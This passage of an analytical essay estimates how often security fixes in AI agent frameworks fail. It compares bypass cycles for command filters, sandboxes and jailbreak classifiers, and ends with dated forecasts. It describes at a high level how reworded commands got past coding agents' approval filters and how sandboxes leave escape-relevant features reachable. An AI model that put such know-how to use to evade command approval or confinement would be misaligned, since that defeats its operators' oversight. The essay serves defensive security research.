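The team then searched the projects' later histories and could determine what had happened to 23 of the gaps that clearly fell within the scope of the original CVE. Developers had closed 14 of them, a median of just over two years after the official fix. In 12 of those cases, the change or a linked issue named the defect. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the team reported them to the projects.

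The longest of the closed gaps lasted nine and a half years. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, added a check to keep unpacked files inside a chosen folder. The check compared paths as plain text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. Nobody corrected it until 2025, when the gap got its own CVE number.

The 40% figure can't be generalized to all fixes. Iranmanesh and colleagues chose flaws they could rebuild and test, so the sample isn't random. Some of their attacks also call a library directly, which an outsider may be unable to do in a real application. The 14 gaps that developers closed equal about 14% of the fixes, and all 23 settled gaps equal about 23%. Those figures are 1.4 and 2.3 times the starting rate of 10%. The estimate uses a multiplier of 1.8, roughly the midpoint, to allow for failures that earlier studies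 missed.

| Kind of fix | Start | Kind of flaw | Unnoticed failures | Estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for code, commands or expressions | 10% | × 2 | × 1.8 | 36% | 20–55% |
| Missing permission check | 10% | × 1 | × 1.8 | 18% | 8–30% |
| Simple path check | 10% | × 0.9 | × 1.8 | 16% | 8–35% |

Each range is meant to have about a four in five chance of containing the true figure. The upper end of the range for path checks is high relative to its central estimate because nearly half of the path-traversal fixes in Iranmanesh and colleagues' Java sample left a gap. Only one of the seven code-injection fixes did. Afonso and colleagues' replays showed the opposite order, and seven cases are too few to overturn it, but they are a reason to doubt that path checks are easy. A path check can block every example in a vulnerability report and still allow some paths it should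 reject.

None of the rows covers structural fixes, such as n8n's deletion of the second evaluation in its forms. Structural fixes should fail much less often, but the holes in Jackson's validator and Keras's allowlist suggest that the rate is above zero.

### An overall figure

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of flaws. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, collected 24 CVEs in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Eleven were command injection or other ways to run code, five were path traversal, and the other eight were mixed. They attributed 18 of the 24 at least partly to poor input checking and four to poor access control. If developers fixed all eleven code-execution flaws with filters, the estimates above would give an overall failure rate of about 26%.

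OpenClaw has a different mix of vulnerabilities. Suwansathit and colleagues attributed only 77 of its 470 advisories to the command filter, and many of the others concerned permissions. That mix gives a failure rate of about 20% for first fixes. Both figures are somewhat too high, because developers repair some injection flaws by removing the dangerous operation. A fair central estimate for agent frameworks as a whole is that 20% of first fixes fail, with a likely range of 12% to 35%.

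That is about twice the rate in the older studies of ordinary software, but most of the difference comes from allowing for unnoticed failures, which ordinary software has too. The estimate gives little reason to think that agent framework developers are worse at fixing vulnerabilities.

The public record will show fewer failures than this. If *h* is between six months and two years, 50% to 94% of the failures will be public two years after the fixes came out. If the true rate is 20%, someone counting in late 2028 would find that 10% to 19% of the fixes from late 2026 had failed.

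### Four kinds of patching compared

| | What maintainers patch | Can they enforce a rule for all inputs? | Time from fix to bypass | What ended or slowed the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization | The list of classes that stored data may create | Yes, if the application can name the classes it needs | About ten days (SharePoint) to almost seven years (Jackson's validator) | Allowlists, especially as the default |
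| Template injection | The operations that an expression may perform | Yes for plain data; very hard if expressions can call methods | Three days (Log4j) to more than five years (Jinja2) | Removing evaluation; allowlists |
| Jailbreaks | A model's tendencies, and classifiers around it | No | Minutes to hours of expert work | Nothing has ended it; layers of classifiers have raised the cost |
| Agent frameworks | Filters, permission checks and path checks around tools | Usually, at the tool; not by reading a command's text | One day (n8n) to 221 days (LangGraph) | Isolation, removing features, or promising less |

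The times are examples from cases that people wrote about, not averages. The figure for jailbreaks measures the effort an expert spends, while the others count calendar days, during many of which nobody may have been looking.

The comparison with jailbreaks holds best for filters that screen text. OpenAI's late-2023 safeguard and the command filters in coding agents stopped known attacks but missed reworded ones.

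A framework can escape the cycle of fixes and bypasses if its maintainer can redesign it to check the operation instead of the text, for example by having the operating system confine an agent to its workspace. AI providers have so far only been able to make each round harder for the attacker.

The two also differ in what counts as success. A provider can reasonably claim progress if a jailbreak takes seven hours to find instead of ten minutes. A framework whose file tool is supposed to stay in one folder has failed if a single request reaches a file outside it, because an attacker can publish that request and anyone can repeat it.

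Fixes for prompt injection include both classifiers and access controls. A classifier that looks for hostile instructions in an email will probably keep failing as jailbreak defences do. A rule that an agent can't send data to unknown servers after reading that email is ordinary access control, so its failures should resemble those of other permission checks.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

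If each fix removes one flaw from a limited supply, a framework should get safer with age. Ozment and Schechter tested this idea in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using 15 releases of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities predated the first of those releases, and that reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. The supply seemed to be shrinking, but slowly, since half of the old flaws they counted lasted at least 2.6 years.

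OpenBSD is close to a best case, because its developers audit their code carefully and 61% of the code hadn't changed since the start of the study. Agent frameworks change much faster, and new code brings new flaws. Their patches are also growing. Afonso and colleagues found that the median fix changed 70 lines in 2025 and 235 (112 if each package counts once) in the first seven months of 2026. These figures overstate the size of the repairs because releases often bundle other changes with a fix, but reviewers can still miss more in a larger change.

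*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark et al., 2010) examined the first few vulnerabilities found in each release of widely used software. New releases often had a "honeymoon", a quiet period before the first vulnerability was found. The paper concluded that the honeymoon's length depended mostly on how familiar attackers were with the code, and much less on the code's quality. A young framework may therefore have no CVEs just because nobody has studied it.

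A raw count of failed fixes is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how much attention researchers give a framework. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories and n8n's eleven escapes came after each became popular enough to attract researchers. A less popular framework with the same mistakes could have no failed fixes on record until 2028.

### What happened to the forecast for 2026

Forecasts of CVE numbers have the same problem. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

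For a few months the central forecast looked accurate. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) wrote that publications up to April were 46% above forecast, but he was comparing them with a lower forecast of 43,757 for the year. His numbers imply about 20,300 CVEs in four months, a pace of 61,000 a year. He raised his projection to 65,632, and SecurityBrief US later reported a revised forecast of close to 70,000.

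Google's count of monthly disclosures then more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. CVE.ICU, which also tracks CVEs, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. If August's pace continues through December, 2026 will finish with between about 114,000 and 117,000 CVEs, barely inside FIRST's interval.

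The forecasters attribute the increase to AI-assisted discovery and more reporting rather than worse software. SecurityBrief US cites a 449% rise in GitHub's security advisories and a 3,119% rise in the CVE numbers VulnCheck assigned, many to old flaws that had never had one. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI search accounts for most of what the company is seeing. FIRST's February outlook also gave median forecasts of 51,018 for 2027 and about 53,000 for 2028 (ITPro, 2026), both of which now look far too low.

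Historical trends were a poor guide once AI systems could search code with little effort, and a wide interval was more useful than a precise median. Both lessons apply to forecasts of failed fixes. Predicting shares and particular events is also safer than predicting totals. If the number of fixes doubles while the failure rate stays the same, the number of failed fixes doubles too, so an increase in that number alone would not show whether patch quality had changed.

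### The case for faster improvement

Maintainers of agent frameworks can use known remedies that Java projects took up to 17 years to adopt. n8n made isolation the default within nine months of its first escape, and LangGraph can usually derive its allowlist automatically.

AI can also help find a bad fix before release if someone tells it to attack the fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent writes a patch and another tries to break it. Every successful attack becomes a test that the next version of the patch must pass. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the first attack.

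The repeated attacks made the patches better. The team tested them against the handwritten attacks, which neither agent had seen. On average, patches written in one attempt blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix also blocked, while the finished patches blocked 84.7%. On attacks that the official fix had missed, the figure rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which almost any project could afford.

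Those results came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and GLM 5.2 did better in the same system. But even the improved patches failed to stop more than a third of the attacks that had bypassed the official fix. The approach reduces the number of failed fixes but doesn't remove the need for a structural fix.

Some evidence from ordinary software is also encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that the yearly number of incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel had generally fallen since 2010, and that developers were correcting them sooner. This evidence is weak because it covers only 26 cases. Recent fixes had also had less time to fail, which would produce the same pattern even if nothing had improved.

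### The case for slower improvement

The makers of coding agents can't remove the dangerous feature, as Log4j's maintainers did, because people use these agents to run commands. Each restriction makes the product worse for somebody, and a vendor that sets safer defaults may lose users to one that doesn't.

AI-written fixes also seem weakest on the flaws that matter most in agent frameworks. Al-Maamari found that a model's repair rate ranged from 45% for infinite loops to 0% for input-checking flaws, which cause most of the MCP vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues found that between 27% and 44% of failed repairs kept the program working but left the attack open. Such a patch is easy to merge by mistake because it passes all the ordinary tests. Both studies used models that are no longer the best, so the gap has probably narrowed.

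Attackers benefit from the same tools. Google's researchers told Greig that criminals may find it easier to use AI to compare versions and study patches than to discover new flaws. Google had counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Finally, isolation only works if somebody maintains it. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. The makers of the underlying isolation engines usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw. The products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions, and one had kept the same default engine for 399 days. A framework can therefore make a sound structural change and still expose its users by shipping an old sandbox.

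The five products also differed in how much they isolated code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 system features that attackers have used in past escapes. It could reach between five and 12 of them, depending on the product. One engine had no published CVEs, but it also had no public continuous fuzzing programme, and they sensibly did not treat the lack of CVEs as a sign of safety.

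The failure rate in the best-maintained frameworks will probably fall by the end of 2028, perhaps from 20% to 15%, because AI review is cheap and the remedies are known. The number of failed fixes will probably still rise, because projects will publish more fixes. A project that went from 100 fixes a year with a 20% failure rate to 200 with a 15% failure rate would go from 20 failures to 30. Projects with one or two maintainers may not improve at all, because they receive the extra reports but lack the people to handle them.

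### Seven predictions

The probabilities below are judgements, as is the estimate they are based on. "Named frameworks" means LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, CrewAI, Semantic Kernel, n8n, Langflow, PraisonAI, Langroid, Agno and OpenClaw.

| | Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least ten new CVEs, in three or more coding agents, let a command run without the approval its filter should have required | End of 2027 | 90% | NVD records published in 2027 |
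| 2 | At least ten new advisories for the named frameworks describe an earlier fix as incomplete or bypassed | End of 2027 | 85% | Text of advisories published in 2027 in GitHub's database |
| 3 | Someone shows that an expression can escape n8n's isolated engine and run commands on the server | End of 2027 | 45% | An n8n advisory or CVE record that names the isolated engine |
| 4 | The CVE Program publishes more than 120,000 records in 2027 | End of 2027 | 75% | The programme's public list, counted in January 2028 |
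| 5 | LangGraph refuses by default to create unlisted types from msgpack checkpoints | End of 2028 | 75% | The default setting in the newest release |
| 6 | At least three of the nine agents in Adversa AI's survey that didn't use a container now run commands in a sandbox or container by default | End of 2028 | 60% | Each agent's documentation |
| 7 | Researchers publish a failure rate for at least 100 agent-framework fixes, chosen without regard to whether they had failed | End of 2028 | 70% | A paper or dataset that states how it chose the fixes |

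The first prediction roughly continues current trends. Advisories about OpenClaw's command filter rose from 46 in February 2026 to 77 in mid-April. Their share of all OpenClaw advisories fell from 24% to 16%, but only because advisories about other parts of the program grew even faster. The prediction could fail if vendors follow Cursor in declaring that their filters aren't a security boundary, because they might then stop issuing CVEs for bypasses.

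The second depends on how candid maintainers are. Failed fixes should be common enough to pass ten easily, but maintainers won't mention the earlier fix in some notices.

The n8n prediction is the hardest to make. Many researchers are looking for bypasses, and the isolated engine has already had one flaw, but that flaw let attackers stop the server, which is much easier than running commands on it. A bypass that works only on servers still using the old engine wouldn't count.

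LangGraph already logs a warning when it creates an unlisted type, and maintainers often use such warnings to prepare users for a stricter default. XStream's maintainers waited more than seven years to make a similar change, so a stricter default in LangGraph by 2028 is far from certain. The sandbox prediction is less likely to come true because several separate teams would have to accept the inconvenience, and some of the nine projects may no longer exist by 2028.

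The seventh would directly test the estimate. If such a study appears and tries other inputs and routes instead of only replaying the original exploit, there is about a 65% chance that it will find a failure rate between 12% and 35%. A study that only replays the exploits should find a much lower rate, probably below 10%.
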